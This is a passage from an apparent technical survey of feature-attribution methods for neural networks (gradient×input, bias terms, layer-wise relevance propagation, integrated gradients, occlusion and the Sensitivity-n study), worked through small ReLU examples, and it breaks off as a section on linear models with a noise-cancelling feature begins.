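$$f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The first example network in the introduction, $3\max(2x_1 - x_2, 0) + 4\max(x_2 - x_1, 0)$, has no biases. At $(2, 1)$ its gradient×input map is $(12, -3)$, which sums to the class score of 9. A ReLU network without biases outputs zero for the zero input, so the contributions also satisfy completeness with a baseline of zero.

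Some researchers remove the biases to get this property. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, describes earlier work on ReLU networks that remove noise from images. Without biases, the cleaned image equals the matrix of derivatives at the noisy image multiplied by the noisy image. Each output pixel is therefore a weighted sum of input pixels, and researchers can inspect the weights.

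### The bias share

Networks with biases need one more step. A bias $b_j$ has the same effect as a weight $b_j$ on an additional input that is always 1. The enlarged network has no biases. If all its inputs, the additional ones included, grow by the factor $k$, then so does its output, and the result above applies to the full list of inputs. The derivative with respect to the additional input of unit $j$ is $b_j\, \partial f / \partial b_j$, and the value of that input is 1. Srinivas and Fleuret thus obtain

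$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The second sum runs over all biases in the network and equals $b_P$, the constant of the current region. In the two-unit example at $(2, 1)$, the derivative of the output with respect to the first unit's bias is 2, and the bias is −1, so this unit adds −2. The output bias adds 0.5, for a total of −1.5. At $(0.3, 0.5)$ the first unit is inactive, so its derivative is zero and only the output bias of 0.5 is left.

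In a linear model, the constant $b$ is also the score of the zero input. A ReLU network has a different constant in each region, and only the one for the region around zero has to match the score there. The two-unit network outputs 0.5 at $(0, 0)$. The output at $(2, 1)$ is 3 higher, but the gradient×input map there sums to 5. The map compares the output with −1.5, the value that the local affine function would have at zero if its region extended that far. So gradient×input generally fails completeness in a ReLU network with biases. (Integrated gradients satisfies it, but its map then varies within a linear region.)

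The bias share can also change abruptly while the output barely changes. At $(0.3, 0.69)$ neither unit is active and gradient×input is zero. At $(0.3, 0.71)$ the first unit is active and gradient×input is $(0.6, 1.42)$, which sums to 2.02. The bias share falls by 2 between these points, so the output rises by only 0.02.

Such terms matter in real image networks, many of which use batch normalisation. In a trained network, this layer subtracts a stored mean from each weighted sum, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Because the stored numbers are fixed, the layer is affine and the network keeps its linear regions, but the layer adds a constant. With a stored mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, a sum $z$ becomes $2z - 6$ before the learned scale and shift, and the −6 acts as a bias even if the network has no bias parameter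 there. Srinivas and Fleuret call these constants implicit biases and observe that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit ones. They give no measurements with this remark, so we can't tell from it how large the bias share of a typical class score is. Because of implicit biases, checking a network's bias parameters is not enough to decide whether gradient×input is nearly complete.

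Adding 100 to a network's output bias changes neither the gradient map nor the gradient×input map. A small change to a bias inside the network doesn't change the gradient either, unless it switches a unit on or off. Two networks with different outputs can therefore have the same gradient map for an image.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose keeping the missing bias terms. Their full-gradient representation consists of the gradient map and the product $b_j\, \partial f / \partial b_j$ for every bias. These numbers are constant inside a linear region, and together with the input they recover the output exactly. The bias terms add one number for each unit, which doesn't fit into a picture of the input. But in a convolutional layer each unit corresponds to a position in the image, so the layer's bias terms can be displayed as a separate map.

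Their method FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each map, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds the results to gradient×input, so the total no longer equals the class score. In one test on photographs, they blackened the lowest-valued pixels, and the output changed least when FullGrad chose them. In another, they removed the highest-valued pixels from the training images and trained a new network, whose accuracy fell most when FullGrad chose the pixels. They compared FullGrad with the gradient map, integrated gradients and other methods, but not with gradient×input alone, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the bias terms. FullGrad did worse than a version without absolute values when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, where the sign of the evidence matters.

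### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The same algebra shows that gradient×input is identical to a method that looks quite different. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below, and so on down to the pixels. Its basic rule divides a unit's share in proportion to what each lower unit added to its weighted sum. If $a_i$ is the output of lower unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$, the relevance of unit $i$ is

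$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i} a_{i} w_{ij} + b_j$$

Shrikumar and colleagues, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, and Ancona and colleagues all prove that in a ReLU network this rule gives gradient×input, as long as the denominator includes the bias. The proof shows by induction that every unit in every layer satisfies

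$$R_i = a_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}$$

In the last hidden layer, the relevance to be divided and the denominator both equal $S$, because the class score is a weighted sum plus a bias. They cancel, leaving $R_i = a_i v_i$. The output weight $v_i$ is the derivative $\partial S / \partial a_i$, so the claim holds for this layer.

Now suppose that it holds for all units $j$ of some layer, so that $R_j = a_j\, \partial S / \partial a_j$. If unit $j$ is active, $a_j = z_j$ and the ReLU has slope 1, so $R_j / z_j = \partial S / \partial z_j$. If it is inactive, $a_j = 0$. Then $R_j$ is zero, and $\partial S / \partial z_j$ is zero as well. In both cases we can replace $R_j / z_j$ by $\partial S / \partial z_j$ in the rule:

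$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_j} = a_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}$$

The last step uses the chain rule. Repeating this layer by layer down to the input, where $a_i = x_i$, gives $R_i = x_i\, \partial S / \partial x_i$. The proof also holds with max-pooling, because LRP passes all the relevance to the position with the largest value, which is also where backpropagation sends the derivative.

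In the two-unit network at $(2, 1)$, the output of 3.5 splits into 4 for the first unit, −1 for the second and 0.5 for the output bias. The first unit's weighted sum is $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$, so its relevance of 4 splits into 4 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and −2 for the bias. The second unit's weighted sum is $2 - 1 = 1$, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The biases total −1.5, and the inputs total 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, which matches the gradient×input map.

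If the denominators leave out the biases, the biases' share is divided among the features. The same calculation then gives about 0.78 and 2.72, which sum to the full 3.5 but are not gradient×input. (The main text of Ancona and colleagues prints the bias inside the sum over the lower units, which would count it once per unit. Their proof correctly counts it once.) Implementations of LRP also add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero. The equality is exact only in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient×input gives this limit directly, without the numerical problem.

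Basic LRP and gradient×input are therefore the same method on a ReLU network, so their agreement in a study is not independent evidence for either. The equivalence doesn't extend to the other LRP rules. One popular rule distributes relevance only along positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues show that as depth increases, its maps depend less on the later layers, which determine the class. For a picture with a cat and a dog, this rule gave almost the same map for both classes.

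The proof uses only one property of the ReLU, that the ratio $a_j / z_j$ of a unit's output to its weighted sum equals its slope. For other activation functions, Ancona and colleagues show that basic LRP multiplies the input by a modified gradient, in which this ratio replaces every slope. With a sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the output near $z = 0$ is about 0.5, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50 while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrates its values on a few features and fails to produce meaningful maps.

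### Smooth activations, attention and normalisation

Many current networks replace the ReLU with a smooth activation function. A common choice is GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than $z$. Its slope changes continuously, so there are no linear regions in which the gradient is constant, and slope times input no longer equals the output. At $z = 1$, GELU outputs about 0.84, but its slope is about 1.08. Srinivas and Fleuret extend their identity to such functions by counting the difference, here about −0.24, as another implicit bias. The terms then add up to the network's output for any smooth activation, but only because this bias is defined as the difference. This bias also varies with the input, whereas the biases of a ReLU network are fixed parameters.

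Other layers change the total in a more systematic way. By Euler's rule for homogeneous functions, if $f(kx) = k^n f(x)$ for all $k > 0$, then

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = n f(x)$$

The proof is the same as above, with $k^n$ in place of $k$. ReLU networks without biases have $n = 1$, and the product $x_1 x_2$ has $n = 2$. At $(2, 3)$ the product equals 6 and its gradient is $(3, 2)$, so its gradient×input map is $(6, 6)$, which sums to 12, twice the output.

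Such products occur in attention, the central layer of the transformer networks behind current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word or image patch) by a list of numbers. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of these lists and calculates the weights from the same lists, so a token affects the result through both its values and the weights. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculate how the total of gradient×input changes across this layer. Under a simplifying assumption, the totals at the layer's input and output differ by a term that depends on the covariance between the tokens' values and the scores that determine the weights. They expect this term to be nonzero in general because the scores are a function of the values.

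Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, both calculated afresh for each input. If all inputs double, the output stays the same. Such a function has $n = 0$, and by Euler's rule its gradient×input map sums to zero, however large the output is. A simple case is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

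At $(3, 4)$ the output is 0.6, the gradient is $(0.128, -0.096)$ and gradient×input is $(0.384, -0.384)$. Batch normalisation doesn't have this effect in a trained network because its stored mean and standard deviation don't grow with the input.

Real layers add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance, so the cancellation is not quite complete. Ali and colleagues prove that the total below the layer equals the total above it times $\varepsilon / (\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 remains. Transformers usually also add a layer's input back to its output, and the part of the total that passes through this direct connection does not cancel.

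Ali and colleagues fix both layers by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Each layer then acts as a linear layer, and ordinary gradient×input on the modified computation preserves the total. On text, images and molecules, their version outperformed existing methods in most tests that add or remove input features.

Golden applies the same idea to complete language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. He freezes the nonlinear part of every normalisation, activation and attention step at its value for one text, then computes the matrix of derivatives. Multiplying this "detached" matrix by the input reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision. The ordinary derivatives don't reproduce the output. *OMENN* (2024) rewrites image networks such as the Vision Transformer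 as a single affine map that depends on the input, with separate matrices for the weights and the biases.

These maps are exact in a weaker sense than the linear model of a ReLU region. That model holds throughout its region, and its coefficients are the true derivatives. As Golden says, the detached matrix is valid only at the input for which he computed it. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) caution in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that modified backward passes need careful interpretation, and use the model's actual gradients in their own method.

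This caution is justified because attributions can add up exactly to the output and still divide it among the features in different ways. In the product $x_1 x_2$, freezing the first factor credits the whole output to the second feature, and freezing the second credits it all to the first. The Llama models multiply two input-dependent terms in each activation layer, and Golden freezes one of them. Freezing the other, together with the sigmoid inside the first, would reproduce the output equally well but could give a different map.

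The frozen version can also miss effects. In the normalisation example, holding the square root at 5 gives contributions of $(0.6, 0)$, which correctly sum to the output. But the second feature's contribution is zero, even though raising that feature from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 0.6 to about 0.51.

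## Tests against the effect of changing the input

A derivative describes the effect of very small changes to the input, but users of saliency maps usually care about larger ones, such as what a classifier would output if part of the picture were missing. In a linear model the slope is constant, so the derivative also gives the effect of large changes. In a ReLU network the slope changes whenever a unit switches on or off, so either map can be wrong about the effect of a large change.

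The two-unit network $f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5$ outputs 3.5 at $(2, 1)$, where its gradient map is $(1, 3)$. Lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 lowers the output by 1, exactly as the gradient predicts. Lowering it from 1 to 0 lowers the output by another 2, twice the prediction, because the second unit switches off at $x_1 = 1$. Raising $x_1$ from 2 switches no unit, so the prediction holds for an increase of any size. The gradient map therefore predicts the effect of a change exactly up to the border of the linear region, and the distance to that border depends on which feature changes and in which direction.

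Gradient×input estimates, to first order, how much the output drops when a feature is set to zero. Since linear regions are convex, the estimate is exact if the original and altered inputs lie in the same region. If they don't, the estimate uses the gradient at the original input for regions where it no longer applies.

### Occlusion and integrated gradients

Occlusion measures the drop directly:

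$$O_i(x) = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

where $x_{[x_i=0]}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to zero.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, follows the straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input and averages the gradient along it:

$$I_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

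By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, so the method satisfies completeness.

Ancona and colleagues rewrite occlusion in the same form, with a zero baseline:

$$O_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]}\big)\, d\alpha$$

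Gradient×input, occlusion and integrated gradients each multiply a feature's value by a slope of the output with respect to that feature. Gradient×input uses the slope at the input. Occlusion uses the average slope as that feature alone goes from zero to its value, and integrated gradients uses the average slope as all features go from zero to their values together. In the two-unit network at $(2, 1)$, these slopes produce three different maps.

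| Method | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |

Gradient×input and occlusion agree on the second feature because no unit switches on or off when $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0. They disagree on the first because the second unit switches off halfway as $x_1$ falls to 0. The slope is 1 before the switch and 2 after it, so the output drops by 3, whereas gradient×input gives 2.

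On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, the first unit is inactive for the first third, where the gradient is $(-1, 1)$. The gradient is $(1, 3)$ for the remaining two thirds. The average gradient is $(1/3, 7/3)$, and multiplying it by the input gives $(0.67, 2.33)$.

Removing both features lowers the output by 3, from 3.5 to 0.5. Only integrated gradients gives scores that sum to 3. Occlusion gives each feature a score of 3, which is correct for removing that feature alone, but the scores sum to 6 because removing either feature lowers the output to 0.5 and then removing the other changes nothing. Gradient×input gives the wrong change for removing the first feature and for removing both.

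Completeness alone does not determine how to divide the 3, because any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete attribution. In this network, raising $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ credits everything to the second feature, $(0, 3)$, and the opposite order gives $(3, 0)$. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives $(1.5, 1.5)$. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it is the only single-path method that satisfies symmetry, meaning that it always gives equal credit to two features with equal values and interchangeable roles in the function. They admit the choice between their method and the Shapley value is somewhat subjective. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first feature, while the Shapley value credits half to each.

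Software approximates the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points, the last of which is the input. With a zero baseline and one point, this is gradient×input. In the two-unit network, ten points give $(0.8, 2.4)$, which sums to 3.2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check the sum against the difference in output between the input and the baseline, and to add points if the two don't match.

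Occlusion also requires choosing how many features to remove at once. Ancona and colleagues covered an image with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares produced maps that focused on the main subject. Sundararajan and colleagues object that when a test perturbs pixels, the score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. This objection applies less here because gradient×input estimates the drop that occlusion measures, whatever its cause.

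### Saturation

Gradient×input can also be zero when setting the input to zero changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient×input are both zero. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 1, because the average slope between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ is 0.5, and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

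Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turn the saturation example into an axiom: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Gradient×input violates this axiom. They also claim that saturation makes gradients focus on irrelevant features in practice. Their support for this is a handful of photographs, where they judge by eye that integrated gradients picks out the distinctive features better.

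With two features, occlusion can fail as well. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1. Setting either feature alone to zero leaves it at 1, and setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Gradient×input and single-feature occlusion both give $(0, 0)$, while integrated gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Photographs probably contain much redundancy of this kind. Srinivas and Fleuret mention a picture of a bicycle, which is still recognisable if any single pixel is removed but much harder to recognise without a wheel.

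Srinivas and Fleuret nevertheless defend the zero attribution in the one-feature example. They write the function as $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - x)$ with $a = b = 1$. At $x = 2$ the ReLU is inactive and the network computes the constant $a$, so their full-gradient representation assigns the whole output of 1 to the bias $a$ and nothing to $b$ or the input. This representation has the advantage of needing no baseline, whereas integrated gradients attributions change with the baseline.

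This accurately describes the region $x > 1$, where the output doesn't depend on $x$, but it doesn't predict that removing the feature lowers the output by 1. The credit given to individual biases also depends on how the network is written. The function $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ matches the original function for every $x$, but at $x = 2$ the credit of 1 now goes to the bias inside the ReLU, and the output bias is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be the same for any two networks that give the same output for every input. The input gradient and the total bias share meet this requirement, but the terms for individual biases don't.

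### Jumps at thresholds

Gradient×input can be far too large just above a threshold, whereas saturation makes it too small. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. Just below $x = 10$, the gradient and gradient×input are both zero. At $x = 10.01$ the output is 0.01, but the gradient is 1, so gradient×input is 10.01. The bias is assigned −10, and the two contributions sum to the output. Setting the feature to zero would lower the output by only 0.01, so gradient×input is about a thousand times too large.

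Occlusion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give 0.01 here and grow smoothly from zero. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose, runs the network on both the actual input and a reference input. It then traces the difference in each unit's activation backwards to divide the difference in output among the inputs.

They say that integrated gradients solves the threshold problem. This holds in their example, where the line from the baseline crosses the border of the region shortly before it reaches the input, so the new slope has little weight in the average. The claim fails when the border passes through the baseline, as the line $x_1 = x_2$ does in the two-unit network. Between $(1.01, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.01)$, integrated gradients jumps from $(0, 1.98)$ to $(0.99, 1.01)$, much as gradient×input does, because the straight lines from zero to these two points run on opposite sides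 of the border for their whole length. Occlusion barely changes, from $(1.98, 2.97)$ to $(1.98, 2.99)$. It can't jump, because it is a difference between two outputs and the output is continuous.

### Why no map can be both complete and constant within a region

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that part of this conflict is unavoidable. Their theorem states that no saliency map for piecewise linear functions can have both weak dependence and completeness in general. Weak dependence means that within a linear region the map depends only on the region's affine function $w_P \cdot x + b_P$, not on where the input lies in the region. The gradient map has this property. Completeness, in their broad version, means that some fixed formula recovers the output from the map and the input.

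The proof is by counting parameters. With $d$ features, the affine function of a region has $d + 1$ parameters, the $d$ coefficients and the constant, but a saliency map has only $d$ entries. Two different affine functions must therefore share a map. A formula that recovered the output from the map and the input would give the same output for both functions at every point of the region, which is impossible because different affine functions can't agree throughout an open region. With one feature, for example, $2x + 1$ and $2x + 5$ both have gradient 2, but their outputs at $x = 1$ are 3 and 7, so no formula can recover the output from the gradient and the input alone.

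(The counting step also requires the map to depend continuously on the parameters. It is possible in principle to encode $d + 1$ numbers in $d$ without loss, for instance by interleaving their digits, but such a code would be useless as a picture.)

The argument also applies to completeness relative to a baseline, where the formula must recover $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$ and may also use the saliency map at the baseline. The linear regions containing the input and the baseline have different constants, and in general the two maps don't determine the difference between them. The exceptions are networks without biases and cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same region, as they always do in a linear model. In a network with biases, integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. Gradient×input satisfies neither, because its entries change with the input inside a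 region and their sum omits the contribution of the biases.

To show what integrated gradients loses, they use a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ where both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ where both are above 1. Their version drops to zero everywhere else, which no ReLU network can do exactly, but the following network has the same values in both squares:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

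The points $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 4)$ all lie in the region where the gradient is $(3, 1)$. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the first point, $(4, 4)$ at the second and $(10, 6)$ at the third. The second feature scores higher at the first point, the two features tie at the second, and the first feature scores higher at the third, although the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature at all three points. Srinivas and Fleuret call the results at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(2, 2)$ counter-intuitive.

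The integrated gradients values are counter-intuitive only as a measure of sensitivity. In the ReLU version, setting $x_1$ to zero at $(1.5, 1.5)$ lowers the output from 6 to 3.5, a drop of 2.5, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it to 2.5, a drop of 3.5. These drops equal the integrated gradients values exactly, as they do at the other two points. Gradient×input gives $(4.5, 1.5)$ at the first point, which matches neither drop, although its entries add up to the output because the constants of this region cancel. Integrated gradients correctly reverses the gradient×input ranking for removal because the slopes differ between small and large values of a feature.

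### The Sensitivity-n study

Ancona and colleagues turned the comparison with removal into a systematic test. An attribution $R$ satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $T$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in T} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[T = 0]})$$

so that the contributions in the set add up to the drop in output when all its features go to zero. For $n = 1$, the only map that satisfies this is occlusion. When $n$ is the number of all features, the condition is completeness. The two-unit network shows that a map can't always satisfy it for every $n$: removing either feature requires contributions of 3 and 3, and removing both requires a sum of 3.

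Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion on a picture of a handwritten 0, using a network with sigmoid units. Integrated gradients gave high values to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. When they set pixels to zero one after another, starting with those each method ranked highest, following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first. After about 20 pixels, the ranking by integrated gradients had the larger effect. Their explanation is that one white pixel in the middle of a 0 hardly matters, but several together do.

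For the full test, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features for each input and calculated the correlation between the summed contributions and the actual drops. They averaged it over about a thousand inputs per dataset and repeated this for values of $n$ from one to about 80% of the features. The methods were gradient×input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion. They applied them to:

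- MNIST digits, with a fully connected and a convolutional network, each in versions with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth relative of the ReLU);
- CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a convolutional ReLU network that was 80.5% accurate;
- 1,000 larger photographs, with Inception V3, a deep image classifier that labelled 95.9% of them correctly;
- film reviews from the IMDB website, with a shallow ReLU network and a recurrent network, each 87.3% accurate.

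Occlusion predicted the effect of removing a single feature perfectly, because that is what it measures, but its correlation with the output change fell steadily as more features were removed together. For large sets of features, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. Gradient×input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods in some cases, including the fully connected digit network with tanh units. They infer that the slope at the input was close to the average slope for each feature in that network. This modestly supports the first-order estimate, but the only case they name is not a ReLU network.

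On the shallow network for film reviews, all methods gave the same results, with almost perfect correlation at nearly every $n$. Each word apparently contributed to the score independently of the others. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a contribution, and their heatmaps looked noisy. A user who reads red pixels in such a map as evidence for the class and blue pixels as evidence against it may often get the two reversed.

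Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the correlations. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a map whose entries were all twice the correct size would still score 1. The random sets consist of scattered pixels, which rarely cover a whole object part such as the bicycle's wheel. Because the digits and photographs had values between −1 and 1, a removed pixel became mid-grey, not black.

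Ancona and colleagues also prove that in a linear model all five methods agree and satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$. They state that this happens only if the model behaves linearly, arguing that a nonlinear model must contain two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. That argument does not hold for functions such as $g$ above, which is nonlinear but is a sum of separate functions of each feature. For $g$, occlusion and integrated gradients agree and satisfy the condition for every $n$.

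The converse can still hold, because it concerns all the methods together and gradient×input fails on $g$. For a sum of separate functions $g_i(x_i)$, gradient×input matches occlusion only if $x_i\, g_i'(x_i) = g_i(x_i) - g_i(0)$ for every value of $x_i$. The solutions are straight lines, except that the slope may change at zero, as in $|x_i|$. So if gradient×input correctly predicts the effect of every removal for all inputs, the model is linear, or at least linear for each combination of signs of its features.

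### Networks without biases as an attribution tool

In one large class of networks, gradient×input gives the same result as integrated gradients without the extra computation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks without biases and a zero baseline. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number switches no unit, so the line from zero to the input stays in one linear region, where the gradient is constant. The average gradient equals the gradient at the input, and

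$$I_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = x_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

More generally, if $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ with $k \geq 1$, integrated gradients is gradient×input divided by $k$. The product $x_1 x_2$ has $k = 2$. At $(2, 3)$, its gradient×input map is $(6, 6)$ and its integrated gradients map is $(3, 3)$, which sums to the output of 6.

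Hesse and colleagues suggest removing the biases from ordinary networks to gain this property. To find out how this affects accuracy, they trained three well-known image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class has one of the five highest scores. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient×input and integrated gradients.

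| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

They call the loss of accuracy marginal. For VGG16 it is, but the ResNet's error rate rises from 7.44% to 8.88%, about a fifth more errors. The differences with biases are more telling for the question of this section. In ordinary trained networks, the two methods disagree by nearly the size of the attributions themselves, so the slope at the input is a poor substitute for the average slope along the line. (The small differences without biases come from the numerical approximation of the integral.)

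They also tested how well the maps rank pixels. In one measure, they blurred the pixels with the lowest signed values first and recorded how high the score of the correct class stayed. On AlexNet without biases, gradient×input and integrated gradients both reached 7.38, while the plain gradient reached 3.87, hardly better than the 3.81 of a random ranking. The gradient did much better on two measures that rank pixels by absolute value, and on one of these it slightly outperformed gradient×input, with 11.25 against 11.68 (lower is better). This suggests that the size of a derivative partly reflects a pixel's importance here, but that its sign is a poor guide to whether the pixel supports the class. They did not report gradient×input for AlexNet with biases, where it would have differed from integrated gradients.

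Speed matters most when a map is part of training. Some researchers penalize unwanted attributions, such as those to features the model should ignore, which requires a new map at every training step. Hesse and colleagues estimate that their approach trains a ResNet-50 about 130 times faster than a method related to integrated gradients that takes 32 samples per step.

Removing biases changes the model as well as the saliency map. Without biases, reducing an image's contrast reduces all class scores by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. The accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet, which has biases, fell sharply at low contrast.

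Even in these networks, where gradient×input agrees with integrated gradients, it can poorly predict the effect of removing a single feature. The bias-free example from the introduction, $3\max(2x_1 - x_2, 0) + 4\max(x_2 - x_1, 0)$, outputs 9 at $(2, 1)$, and both methods give $(12, -3)$. Setting the second feature to zero raises the output by 3, as predicted. But setting the first to zero lowers it by only 5, from 9 to 4, because the second unit switches on once $x_1$ falls below 1.

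### Gradient×input plus a remainder

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that, for a twice differentiable model, any attribution method that satisfies three axioms equals gradient×input plus a remainder. The method must be complete relative to a fixed baseline $\bar{x}$, give zero to a feature that never affects the output, and be linear, so that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

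The proof splits the model $f$ into its first-order Taylor expansion around the input $x$ and the rest, $R$:

$$f(z) = f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}(z_i - x_i) + R(z)$$

By linearity, the method can be applied to each term separately. The constant $f(x)$ adds nothing to any feature's attribution. The term for feature $i$ depends only on that feature, so it adds nothing to the attributions of the others. By completeness, feature $i$ receives the term's whole change between baseline and input, $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\, \partial f(x) / \partial x_i$. With a zero baseline, this is the gradient×input entry. The rest of the attribution comes from $R$.

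Their expansion can use any point $x_0$ in place of $x$. The same methods therefore also equal the gradient at any other point, multiplied by $x - \bar{x}$, plus a different remainder. The decomposition has little content unless the remainder is small, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove a bound. For $d$ features with values between 0 and 1, the length of the remainder is at most

$$\frac{L_x\, d\, M}{2}$$

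where $M$ is the largest curvature of the model (the maximum norm of its matrix of second derivatives). The number $L_x$ comes from an additional assumption, that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ at every input, the method's attributions for them at $x$ differ by at most $L_x \delta$. In a linear model $M$ is zero, and every method in the family gives exactly gradient×input.

The additional assumption holds for the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, because that method averages differences between outputs. It doesn't hold for integrated gradients. Adding $\delta \sin(k(x_1 - x_2))$ to a model changes its output by at most $\delta$, but with a zero baseline it changes the attributions at $(1, 1)$ by $\delta k$ and $-\delta k$, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large. This bound therefore doesn't apply to integrated gradients, although the decomposition does.

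ReLU networks have no second derivative at the borders of their regions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau include these networks by smoothing them slightly, then reducing the smoothing to zero. But as the smoothing narrows, the bend at each border sharpens, so $M$ grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. Even for smooth models, the bound grows with the number of features.

The size of the remainder in ReLU networks has to be measured, and the ImageNet comparison suggests that it is often large. In the two-unit network at $(2, 1)$, the remainder is $(-1.33, -0.67)$ for integrated gradients and $(-0.5, -1.5)$ for the Shapley value. Both sum to −2 because gradient×input sums to 5, while the output drops by only 3 when the input is set to zero. The remainder would have the same sum for every complete method with a zero baseline.

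## Linear models tested on data with a known signal

In a linear model, both maps describe the model exactly. But many people use saliency maps to learn about the data, such as which brain region changes in a disease. A correct coefficient shows whether the model uses a feature, not whether that feature carries information about the target. Researchers can measure this difference on artificial data, because they choose which features contain the signal.

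### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose one sensor records a signal $s$ mixed with interference $d$, and a second sensor records only the interference:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

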